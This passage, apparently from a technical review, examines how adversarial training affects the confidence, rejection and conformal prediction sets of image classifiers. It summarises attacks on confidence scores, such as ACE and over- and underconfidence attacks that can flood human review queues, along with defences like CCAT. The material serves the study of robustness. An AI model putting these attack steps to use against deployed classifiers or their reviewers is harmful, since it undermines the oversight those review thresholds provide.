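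Under PGD, the standard models were more confident when wrong than when right, so their confidence failed to identify errors. The robust models' confidence still separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. The result was similar in a test of whether low confidence can detect an attack, which mixed correctly classified clean images with misclassified attacked ones. Robust models detected PGD examples and standard models did not, while both partly detected Square Attack examples.

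For Square Attack and corrupted images, Grabinski and colleagues report in their results that confidence predicts errors better in robust models, but they conclude in their discussion that robust and non-robust models do equally well. Given this inconsistency, the advantage of robust models is clear only for PGD, which resembles the attacks used in training.

On 10,000 clean ImageNet images, a standard model separated right from wrong predictions by confidence better than any robust model did. Grabinski and colleagues compared the models using precision-recall curves, which favour accurate models, and the standard model was also the most accurate. Under PGD and Square Attack, the largest robust model did best.

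Among adversarially trained networks with different pooling layers, those with frequency low cut pooling had the highest AUROC under both attacks and about the same AUROC as the others on clean images.

### A benchmark of adversarial training methods

Grabinski and colleagues' averages combine models trained with many different losses. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) trained its own models to compare the losses directly. The models were a large network (WideResNet-34-10) and a smaller one (PreActResNet-18), trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four ways of randomly altering the training images. Each run lasted 200 epochs, and each result is an average over three random seeds.

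The benchmark compares plain adversarial training and TRADES with four more recent methods. Two of these add adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. IKL-AT replaces the divergence in TRADES with a modified version, and TRADES-EMFF combines evidence from several sets of features. The benchmark includes no model trained without adversarial training, so it can't show how adversarial training itself changes the ranking.

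The comparison is controlled except that IKL-AT and EV-AT (Sournac and colleagues' own method) used twice the learning rate of the other methods and a different schedule. Plain adversarial training and TRADES shared the same settings.

The table gives the results for the large network on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation. The attacks have a budget of 8/255, and PGD runs for 20 steps. All figures except AURC are percentages, and AURC is multiplied by 100.

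| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean AURC | Clean AUROC | AutoAttack accuracy | AutoAttack AUROC | PGD accuracy | PGD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1 | 3.40 | 86.8 | 51.6 | 97.5 | 54.7 | 77.7 |
| Plain with AWP | 85.3 | 3.65 | 85.1 | 53.6 | 96.6 | 58.0 | 76.6 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 5.23 | 79.9 | 52.9 | 93.0 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9 | 4.82 | 81.0 | 55.9 | 93.9 | 59.2 | 78.2 |
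| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 4.75 | 81.4 | 56.2 | 93.2 | 59.6 | 77.6 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0 | 5.05 | 80.1 | 50.4 | 93.2 | 54.2 | 76.5 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 2.78 | 85.7 | 55.4 | 97.0 | 59.0 | 79.1 |

Plain adversarial training and TRADES are almost equally accurate on clean images, but TRADES's confidence is much worse at separating correct predictions from errors. Plain adversarial training has the higher clean AUROC in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and augmentation, by 3 to 8 points. With the large network and basic augmentation on CIFAR-100, both methods classify about 61% of clean images correctly, but AURC is 16.4 for plain adversarial training and a worse 20.6 for TRADES.

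AURC and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so these results don't show how confident the models were or whether the poorer ranking came from the flatter outputs that a TRADES penalty can favour.

### Separating accuracy from ranking

Sournac and colleagues' main metric is AUGRC, which averages the share of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong. Lower is better. To see what it measures, draw two inputs at random and use the confidence of the second as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first is wrong and still accepted. If the model's accuracy is $a$, then

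$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{(1-a)^2}{2} + a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

The first term is the chance that both inputs are misclassified and the first input has the higher confidence. The second term is the chance that the first input is misclassified, the second is classified correctly, and the first has the higher confidence. The formula reproduces the published figures to within rounding.

On clean images, AUGRC is 2.8 for plain adversarial training and 3.8 for TRADES (again multiplied by 100). The accuracy terms are nearly equal, at 1.1 and 1.2, so almost all of the gap comes from the ranking.

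Under AutoAttack, accuracy accounts for most of the AUGRC. Plain adversarial training has an AUGRC of 12.3, of which 11.7 comes from accuracy and 0.6 from ranking. IKL-AT has an AUGRC of 11.3, with 9.6 from accuracy and 1.7 from ranking. IKL-AT ranks its errors less well but has the better overall score because it makes fewer of them.

This matters for one of the paper's main claims. Sournac and colleagues cite IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP as methods that combine high accuracy under AutoAttack with a comparatively weak AUGRC. But in their table for basic augmentation, these two have the lowest, and therefore best, AUGRC under AutoAttack of the six existing methods. Both do rank predictions by confidence less well than plain adversarial training, but AUGRC does not show this.

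Under attack, the models still rank their errors far better than chance, though imperfectly, so the researchers' further conclusion that "uncertainty no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions" is too strong. Their evidence is the coverage that models can reach under AutoAttack with selective risk kept at 5%. For models trained with AugMix, one of the four augmentation schemes, coverage was 26% for TRADES with AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. At these models' accuracies, a perfect ranking would allow 53% to 58% coverage, and a random one would allow almost none.

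### Why errors under AutoAttack are easy to reject

Every method in the table has a higher AUROC under AutoAttack than on clean images. An attack that made a model's errors easier to recognise would work poorly against a system that can abstain.

This is probably because AutoAttack is designed only to change the predicted label, and two of its four attacks, FAB and Square Attack, tend to produce misclassified images near the decision boundary, where confidence is low. The effect may be larger if the evaluation scores images that survive all four attacks in their original form, because correct predictions on those images keep their full clean confidence.

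PGD continues past the decision boundary, so the errors it causes are more confident. It also lowers the confidence of correct predictions that it fails to overturn. AUROC under PGD is only 76% to 79% for all seven methods, and plain adversarial training loses its lead over TRADES. With the AutoAugment scheme, plain adversarial training reaches 69.8%, well below the 75.8% for TRADES.

AutoAttack is therefore a stronger test of accuracy than PGD but a weaker test of rejection. For plain adversarial training with basic augmentation, accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under PGD (51.6% vs. 54.7%), but so is AUGRC (12.3 vs. 15.8).

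Sournac and colleagues evaluated the models with AutoAttack and with PGD at 20 and 100 steps. These attacks try to cause misclassification but do not target the rejection rule. An attacker who also manipulates the confidence score could do more damage than the benchmark results indicate.

### Evidential adversarial training

EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, changes what the network outputs. In place of a single set of class probabilities, the network produces a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. For each class $k$ it outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$, and the parameters and predicted probabilities are

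$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_j \alpha_j$$

The parameters (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their totals $S$ are 10 and 100, and the larger total means the distribution is more tightly concentrated around those probabilities. An ordinary softmax output has no equivalent of $S$.

The training loss has two parts. One fits the evidence to the labels of clean images and penalises evidence for wrong classes. The other penalises the difference between $\log \alpha$ on the clean image and on an attacked version, where the attack searches for the largest such difference. The loss resembles TRADES, except that it also penalises changes in $S$.

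Sournac and colleagues justify the second part with a bound on entropy. If an attack shifts a total probability of $\delta$ between classes, entropy changes by at most

$$\delta \log(C-1) + h(\delta), \qquad h(\delta) = -\delta\log\delta - (1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$$

An input keeps the same accept-or-reject decision if its clean entropy is further from the threshold than this bound. The required margin is large, however, at 0.54 nats for ten classes and $\delta = 0.1$.

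For the large network on CIFAR-10, averaged over clean and AutoAttack inputs and all four augmentation schemes, EV-AT reached 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.5. The best existing method by AUGRC, TRADES with AWP, had 70.3% and 7.7. Averaged over clean and AutoAttack inputs, EV-AT had the lowest AUGRC in 13 of the 16 combinations. Plain adversarial training beat it in two, both with the smaller network on CIFAR-10, and IKL-AT beat it in one, with the larger network on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, the researchers compared EV-AT only with IKL-AT, and EV-AT had the lower AUGRC with both augmentation schemes they tried.

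Some of this gain comes from EV-AT's weight perturbation rather than its evidential output. Removing the perturbation raised the AUGRC for AugMix from 6.7 to 8.2. Plain adversarial training without weight perturbation scored 7.9. Aiming the training attack at the evidence did not help rejection, since an ordinary cross-entropy attack gave a slightly lower AUGRC of 6.4.

The rejection score also contributed to EV-AT's results. When Sournac and colleagues scored every method by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, the existing methods' figures on clean inputs did not change, while EV-AT's rose from 2.64 to 2.85 with Cutout and from 2.78 to 3.00 with AugMix. EV-AT's main results therefore seem to use a different score, even though the method's description specifies entropy. When all methods used entropy, EV-AT still had the lowest average AUGRC over clean and PGD inputs, but with Cutout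 its lead over TRADES with AWP was only 0.5 (8.0 compared with 8.5).

### Conformal prediction

An unsure classifier can also return several labels instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction produces sets of labels that are guaranteed to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Papers on the method call this rate coverage, but this report calls it the inclusion rate to distinguish it from the share of inputs a selective classifier accepts.

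The simplest version, as described by Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, works in three steps:

1. For each of $n$ held-out labelled inputs, compute the score $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class.
2. For an inclusion rate of 90%, find the value $Q$ that a share $0.9\,(1 + 1/n)$ of the scores do not exceed.
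3. For a new input, return every class whose probability is at least $1 - Q$.

The guarantee holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, as long as the new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A poor classifier needs larger sets to meet it. An attack at test time changes the distribution of the new inputs, so the guarantee no longer holds unless the held-out inputs are attacked in the same way.

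Flat probabilities tend to enlarge the prediction sets, most visibly in the common variant adaptive prediction sets (APS). APS adds classes from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a threshold, leaving aside a random rule for the last class. With a threshold of 0.9, the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 give a set of one class. At a temperature of 4, the same logits give 0.543, 0.257 and 0.200, and the set contains all three classes.

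But the threshold comes from the held-out data, so it adapts to the model. If the top class is nearly always right, a flatter model gets a lower threshold, and the sets can stay small. With two classes and the score $1 - p_y$, the threshold compensates exactly, so changing the temperature doesn't change any set. Set size therefore depends, much as AUROC does, on how probabilities compare across inputs and classes, and high entropy alone does not determine it.

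### Set sizes after adversarial training

*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested three conformal methods on standard models. On clean images, the average prediction set had 1.03 classes for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. Under PGD attack, the sets still included the true class at a good rate, but they contained nearly every class, which made them almost useless.

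Adversarially trained models did much better. Liu and colleagues measured APS set sizes under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART, a variant that gives more weight to misclassified examples. Inclusion rates were between 92% and 95%.

| Dataset | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.54 (0.04) | 2.49 (0.03) | 3.07 (0.05) |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.29 (0.59) | 12.22 (0.50) | 15.26 (0.65) |
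| Caltech-256 | 23.73 (1.68) | 22.82 (1.37) | 28.89 (2.83) |
| CUB-200 | 17.75 (0.71) | 22.29 (0.96) | 25.01 (1.23) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TRADES and MART often enlarge the sets, and attribute this to the higher entropy of these methods' predictions on attacked images. The table supports the conclusion for MART, but for TRADES only on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. The TRADES sets are clearly smaller on CIFAR-100 and slightly smaller on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256.

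The entropy comparison covers three datasets, so TRADES must have both higher entropy and a smaller average set size on at least two of them. Entropy therefore doesn't reliably predict set size when the training losses differ. The TRADES models were also more accurate under attack on every dataset except CUB-200, and this may explain the pattern better.

Changing entropy within one method gives more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues added output entropy, with a weight of 0.3, to the loss of plain adversarial training. This penalises uncertain outputs, the opposite of entropy maximisation. Entropy on attacked images fell, and the prediction sets became substantially smaller while still meeting the inclusion target. They chose the weight from four candidates using CIFAR-100 and applied it to every dataset.

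Low entropy helps only if the probability goes to the true class, so Liu and colleagues' second change weights each training example by where the true class ranks among the predicted probabilities. This concentrates training on the examples most likely to yield smaller sets. They prove that the weighted loss is an upper bound on the expected set size. Combining the two changes reduced set sizes on all four datasets, whether the starting point was plain adversarial training, TRADES or a third method.

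Qian and Xing also found that adversarial training gives smaller sets than standard training when test inputs are attacked. Their result agrees in direction with Liu and colleagues'. However, they trained and tested with a one-step attack, which is much weaker than AutoAttack, so their result gives little idea of set sizes under strong attacks.

They also studied the case where the strength of the test attack is unknown. Attacking the held-out inputs more strongly raises the threshold and enlarges the sets, which raises the inclusion rate. A moderate attack on the held-out inputs can keep the rate near its target over a range of test attacks, for example between 87% and 93% for a target of 90%.

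An attacker can also enlarge the prediction set by adding wrong classes, as *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes. In the paper's example, class 1 is correct and the set grows from {1, 2} to {1, 2, 3}. The set still includes the true label, so the inclusion rate does not fall, but the prediction becomes less useful.

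## Attacks aimed at the confidence score

A selective classifier can fail by accepting a wrong prediction or rejecting a correct one, and an attacker can cause either failure without changing the predicted label. Standard robustness tests don't measure either failure. Adversarial training gives some protection, but the models whose entropy changes least under attack mostly had flat softmax outputs already, and flat outputs don't make rejection more reliable. A method that trains models to give low confidence on perturbed inputs did well against unfamiliar attacks in its first evaluation, but a stronger attack later removed much of that advantage.

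### Two ways to defeat a rejection rule

Suppose a system accepts predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person for review. An overconfidence attack might raise the confidence of a wrong prediction from 0.6 to 0.9, so that the system accepts the error. An underconfidence attack might lower the confidence of a correct prediction from 0.95 to 0.7, so that a person has to review it. An attacker who does this to many inputs can overwhelm the reviewers.

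Because AutoAttack aims only to change the predicted class, accuracy under it gives little information about either failure.

Ordinary PGD already gets many errors past a confidence threshold. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a threshold meant to keep 95% of correct predictions. Rejection raised accuracy from 82.7% to 87.4% on clean images, but only from 53.6% to 57.2% under ten-step PGD.

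### Reversing the ranking without changing a label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack on the ranking itself, called ACE (attack on confidence estimation). It works in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence with respect to the input.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every value in the direction that raises confidence.
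3. If the predicted class has changed, halve $\varepsilon$ and try again, up to a fixed number of times. If no attempt works, leave the image as it was.

The attack doesn't change accuracy, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would miss it. The attacker needs the true labels, or a good substitute such as the predictions of another accurate model.

On ImageNet, an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 network classified 77.7% of images correctly. Under an attack with a budget of 0.005 on a 0 to 1 scale, about a third of the usual ImageNet budget, nearly all of the network's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The average selective risk over all coverages (AURC) rose from 6.9% to 55.3%.

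That is almost the worst possible value. If every error has higher confidence than every correct prediction, a model with error rate $e$ has a selective risk of 1 up to coverage $e$ and of $e/c$ at any larger coverage $c$. The area under this curve is

$$\text{AURC}_{\max} = e + e\log\frac{1}{e}$$

which is 55.8% for this network.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained model, an EfficientNet-B0 trained with AdvProp. In the table, a white-box attacker has full access to the network, and a black-box attacker computes the perturbations on other networks.

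| Attack | Budget | AURC, ordinary training (%) | AURC, AdvProp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| White-box | 0.00005 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 29.2 | 14.5 |
| White-box | 0.005 | 55.3 | 57.0 |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| Worst possible ranking | – | 55.8 | 57.4 |

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection against ACE. The results at the largest white-box budget support this conclusion, because the attack almost completely reversed both rankings. At a budget of 0.0005, however, AURC rose by only 7 points for the AdvProp model, compared with 22 for the ordinary one. This matters little for image files, because 0.0005 is about an eighth of the smallest change that an 8-bit colour value can record. AdvProp also roughly halved the damage from the black-box attack with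 a budget of 0.005, which is more realistic.

AdvProp is also a poor substitute for the robust models in the earlier sections. It is designed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and it keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images but uses only the clean-image statistics at test time. The experiment therefore does not show how a network trained with PGD at 4/255 would behave.

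Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training concentrates on examples that cross the decision boundary, which takes larger perturbations than ACE needs. They propose training on ACE examples or on a range of smaller perturbation budgets. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Obadinma and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind in 2024 that trains on perturbations that make calibration as bad as possible.

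### The uncertainty span

Ledda and colleagues asked how well existing robust models resist such attacks without a special defence. They measured the range of entropy that an attacker can reach within the budget, which they call the uncertainty span:

$$\text{span}(x) = H\bigl(p(x+\delta^{\uparrow})\bigr) - H\bigl(p(x+\delta^{\downarrow})\bigr)$$

The overconfidence perturbation $\delta^{\downarrow}$ minimises the cross-entropy between the model's output and the class it already predicts. The underconfidence perturbation $\delta^{\uparrow}$ minimises the cross-entropy between the output and a uniform distribution over the classes. Neither attack needs the true label. Ledda and colleagues ran each attack for 150 PGD steps on the 23 RobustBench models whose calibration on clean inputs they had measured, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

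Kang 2021, whose gradients are unreliable, has the smallest average span on CIFAR-10, at 0.15 nats. Among the other 14 models, the average ranges from 0.34 nats for Addepalli 2022 to 0.92 for Xu 2023. On ImageNet, it ranges from 1.35 nats for the larger ConvNeXt model to 2.27 for Engstrom 2019.

ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, which accounts for much of the difference between the datasets. As a share of the maximum entropy, the spans are 15% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. But the ImageNet attacks had half the budget, so even equal shares would mean the ImageNet models are easier to manipulate.

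Robust accuracy only loosely predicts the span. Xu 2023 has the largest span on CIFAR-10 despite a robust accuracy of 64%, while Addepalli 2022 has the smallest reliable span with a robust accuracy of 52%.

These figures are lower bounds because PGD may miss a perturbation that moves entropy further. The span also leaves out the most harmful attack on a selective classifier, which turns a correct prediction into a confident error. Such an attack can leave entropy unchanged, for example by changing two-class probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The overconfidence attack does not search for these errors because it always pushes towards the class already predicted.

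### Calibration under attack

The overconfidence attack reinforces the existing prediction, so it should leave accuracy unchanged and affect signed calibration error only by changing confidence. On ImageNet, all four ResNet models were overconfident under this attack by 12 to 28 percentage points, while the four Swin and ConvNeXt models stayed underconfident by 1 to 7 points.

About half of that difference was there before the attack. On clean images, the Swin and ConvNeXt models were underconfident by 17 points on average, compared with 6 for the ResNets. The other half arose because the attack raised the average confidence of the newer models by about 14 points and that of the ResNets by about 25.

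On CIFAR-10, the starting level matters much more. In the models other than Kang 2021, the attack raised confidence by 7 to 15 points, while underconfidence on clean inputs ranged from 9 to 39 points. Engstrom 2019 went from 9 points underconfident to 6 points overconfident. Addepalli 2022 went from 39 to 29 points underconfident, so the attack, if anything, improved its calibration, but it was still badly calibrated.

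### Whether high entropy protects a model

Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes overconfidence attacks harder because it raises entropy, as their theorem predicts for two classes. An attacker must then reduce entropy by more to reach a given value. This is true if the rejection threshold is the same for every model. If the operator sets the threshold by coverage instead, a model with higher entropy gets a higher entropy threshold, so the attacker's target entropy is also higher.

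An attack's entropy span can be small simply because the softmax temperature is high. Take a ten-class model whose nine wrong classes always have equal logits, and suppose an attack can move the correct class's lead over them anywhere between 2 and 6. Entropy then ranges from 0.15 to 1.89 nats. Dividing all the logits by 4 reduces the lead to between 0.5 and 1.5, and entropy then ranges from 2.10 to 2.29 nats. The span shrinks by 89%, from 1.74 to 0.19 nats, but the order of inputs by entropy stays the same, so a threshold set for the same coverage accepts the same inputs, attacked or not. Dividing the span by the maximum entropy does not correct for this.

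A ranking test is more informative, and Ledda and colleagues ran one on six CIFAR-10 models. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 800 unfamiliar images, drawn from ten similar-looking CIFAR-100 classes that the models had never seen, and used entropy to tell the two groups apart. AUROC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a random familiar one. They then attacked the unfamiliar images to make the models confident about them.

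| Model | Clean underconfidence (points) | Mean span (nats) | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, 4/255 | AUROC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui 2023 | 32 | 0.347 | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.651 |
| Wang 2023 (larger) | 27 | 0.374 | 0.836 | 0.767 | 0.674 |
| Wang 2023 (smaller) | 29 | 0.380 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.655 |
| Gowal 2021 (larger) | 9 | 0.555 | 0.830 | 0.764 | 0.676 |
| Rebuffi 2021 | 19 | 0.560 | 0.818 | 0.741 | 0.642 |
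| Xu 2023 | 15 | 0.920 | 0.840 | 0.587 | 0.348 |

The Gowal model has a span 60% larger than the Cui model's and is far less underconfident, yet it lost slightly less AUROC under attack. The first five models all lost between 0.15 and 0.18, whatever their entropy level, so high starting entropy evidently shifted the scale without giving them extra protection. Xu 2023 did stand out by its span, and its AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning it usually gave higher confidence to the attacked unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones.

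When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits from MNIST, the same attack lowered every model's detection score by less than 0.1. Xu 2023 scored highest, with 0.943 before the attack and 0.914 after it. Cui 2023 had high entropy on familiar images but was poor at detecting very unfamiliar ones, scoring only 0.602 even without an attack.

A small span can still affect many decisions. The Cui, Peng and two Wang models have clean entropies spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1.8 nats, and their average spans are 0.35 to 0.38 nats. If the underconfidence attack accounts for half the span, it raises entropy by about 0.18 nats. That would push roughly 15% of all inputs over any threshold near the middle of the entropy range.

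The test included no ordinarily trained models. Ledda and colleagues refer instead to their 2023 experiments, in which small perturbations could make an ordinary network less uncertain about unfamiliar images than about any familiar one. Compared with that result, five of the six robust models did well.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Instead of relying on a side effect, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train the network to be unsure about perturbed inputs so that a threshold can reject them. Their method, CCAT, replaces the label of a perturbed example with a mixture of the true label and a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

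$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \bigl(1-\lambda(\delta)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

Here $\text{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the true class, and $\rho$ controls how fast the target flattens as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues use $\rho = 10$. With ten classes, a perturbation of a tenth of the budget lowers the true class's target from 1 to 0.41, and half the budget lowers it to 0.101, almost exactly the uniform value of 0.1.

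Standard adversarial training trains the model to predict the true label with full confidence on every perturbed input. CCAT resembles label smoothing, except that the amount of smoothing depends on the size of the perturbation. Half of each training batch is clean and keeps its ordinary labels, so the model is still trained to be fully confident on clean images. Unlike the standard training attack, CCAT's attack maximises the highest probability of any wrong class, because a wrong prediction with low confidence would be rejected.

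Stutz and colleagues expect this behaviour to carry over to perturbations outside the training budget. A network can give uniform predictions throughout the space between images of different classes, whereas it cannot stay confident of one class in every direction from an image, because some directions eventually lead to images of other classes.

They also show that CCAT can avoid a conflict between labels. Suppose there are only two inputs, a distance $\varepsilon$ apart and with different labels, and the first occurs with probability $p_0$. An attacker can move either input onto the other, so the best classifier under standard adversarial training gives both inputs the more common label and has an error rate of $\min(p_0, 1-p_0)$. CCAT instead trains the classifier to give a uniform output on an example moved that far. This target favours neither class, so the clean label decides the prediction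 at each point and the error rate is zero.

### Measuring robustness when the model can reject

To evaluate such a classifier, Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold $\tau$ so that it keeps 99% of correctly classified clean examples. With $f(x)$ as the predicted class and $\kappa(x)$ as the confidence, their robust error over $N$ test examples is

$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;\kappa(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau} \mathbf{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n]}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[\kappa(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]}$$

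where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the examples for which the system accepts at least one permitted version, and the numerator counts those for which it accepts a misclassified version. If the system accepts some version of 80 out of 100 examples, and a misclassified version of 40, the robust error is 50%.

The table shows this error in percent. CCAT and standard adversarial training used the same architecture and the same mix of clean and attacked images, with a per-pixel training budget of 0.03. TRADES used a much larger network. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

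| Dataset and method | No attack | Per-pixel, 0.03 | Per-pixel, 0.06 | Euclidean, 2 | Sum of changes, 24 | 10 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 13.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 | 36.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 2.5 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 73.6 |
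| SVHN, CCAT | 2.1 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 3.5 |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT did slightly worse than standard adversarial training against the attack used in training, but much better against three of the four unseen kinds of attack. Doubling the per-pixel budget defeated both methods. CCAT also made far fewer errors on clean images. On SVHN, CCAT did better in every comparison.

### Later evaluations

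In the original CCAT experiments, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the most damaging result for each image. On SVHN, the best single run against standard adversarial training gave a robust error of 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%. Against CCAT, the best single run gave only 23.6%, while the combination gave 39.1%. This larger gap shows that different runs succeeded on different images, so more runs or a better attack would probably find further errors. CCAT's near-uniform outputs also make confidence almost flat around the edge of the budget, which leaves gradient-based attacks with little gradient to follow.

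Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, measured robustness with detection, the share of examples that the model classifies correctly when clean and either classifies correctly or rejects under every permitted perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a stronger attack lowered CCAT's score from 43.7% to 27.7% for the type of perturbation used in training, and from 38.2% to 8.8% for an unseen type. Much of CCAT's apparent advantage against unseen attacks may therefore have come from gradient masking.

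Pang and colleagues object that CCAT's targets control the probability of the true class, while a rejection rule uses the largest probability, which belongs to another class whenever the model is wrong.

Both robustness measures also count the rejection of a perturbed input as harmless, so they don't capture underconfidence attacks. CCAT is highly vulnerable to these. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.4, Chen and colleagues measured a robustness with detection of 75.5% for CCAT, which rejected only 1.8% of clean images. But for 99.3% of the test images, CCAT rejected some version perturbed by no more than 0.02. An attacker could therefore send almost any image to the review queue with a change a twentieth the size of the budget. CCAT is trained to behave this way, since with $\rho = 10$ a perturbation of a twentieth of the training budget already lowers the target for the true class to 0.64.

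Chen and colleagues instead count rejection as an error when the perturbation is smaller than a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget. For two classes, they prove how much a reject option can help. Start with any classifier that never rejects, and modify it to reject every input within a distance $r\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. The modified classifier's error is then no larger than the original's robust error at the budget

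$$\max(\alpha + r,\; 1-r)\,\varepsilon$$

The best choice, $r = (1-\alpha)/2$, gives an effective budget of $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$. If rejecting a perturbed input never counts as an error, the effective budget is half the real one. If it always counts as an error, there is no gain.

This construction rejects inputs by their distance from the decision boundary, without using confidence. Chen and colleagues' practical method, CPR, follows the same idea. It rejects an input if a small adversarial perturbation changes the predicted class, so softmax temperature does not affect the rule. On CIFAR-10, CPR lowered the combined loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods, under both seen and unseen attacks.

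### Entropy attacks on Bayesian networks

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tested attacks that raise entropy on some inputs and lower it on others. They attacked Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Half the test set was MNIST digits, which the networks had learned, and half was Fashion-MNIST clothing images, which they had not. The attack made the networks misclassify the digits and be uncertain about them, and made the networks certain about the clothing images. The system then rejected the half of the inputs with the highest entropy.

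Two networks were trained against varied attacks, one with a mixture of known attacks and the other with perturbations from a separate neural network. At every attack strength, both were more accurate on accepted inputs than defences that try to undo the perturbation at test time, although those defences sometimes did better when the system could not reject inputs.

Standard adversarial training did badly in these experiments. In a separate test on digits alone, an attack that only raised entropy cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87% to 79%, and an undefended network's from 96% to 89%. Even without an attack, the adversarially trained network's average cross-entropy was 2.82 nats, worse than the 2.30 nats of a uniform guess. Since it was right 87% of the time, it must have been extremely confident in many of its errors, whereas most RobustBench models are underconfident.

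Arce and colleagues trained this baseline with one-step attacks, and its accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 14%. Adding random noise to the one-step attack raised that accuracy to 67% and lowered the clean cross-entropy to 0.37 nats. The poor result therefore reflects a weak form of adversarial training and is weak evidence about networks trained with PGD.

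## Entropy regularisation as a replacement for adversarial training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it runs an attack on every batch of training images. If its benefit came from making outputs less confident, a loss term that lowers confidence directly could give the same benefit with almost no extra computation. Papers from 2019 and 2020 tested this idea, and some of the resulting networks looked about as robust as adversarially trained ones under short attacks but lost most of that robustness under longer ones. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only to maximise entropy classified 37.5% of images correctly under ten steps of PGD and 5.0% under forty.

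### Three ways to penalise confidence

Entropy maximisation subtracts a multiple of the output's entropy from the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\log p_y - \lambda H(p)$$

Label smoothing of strength $\gamma$ moves a share $\gamma$ of the target probability from the true class to all $C$ classes equally:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\gamma)\log p_y - \frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_k \log p_k$$

Logit squeezing penalises large logits and does not refer to the probabilities. In the form that Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, use, the loss is

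$$L_{\text{squeeze}} = -\log p_y + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k z_k^2$$

Entropy maximisation and label smoothing are close relatives. Write $u$ for the uniform distribution, which gives every class $1/C$. Jin and colleagues rewrite the two losses as

$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\log p_y + \lambda D_{KL}(p\,\|\,u) - \lambda\log C$$

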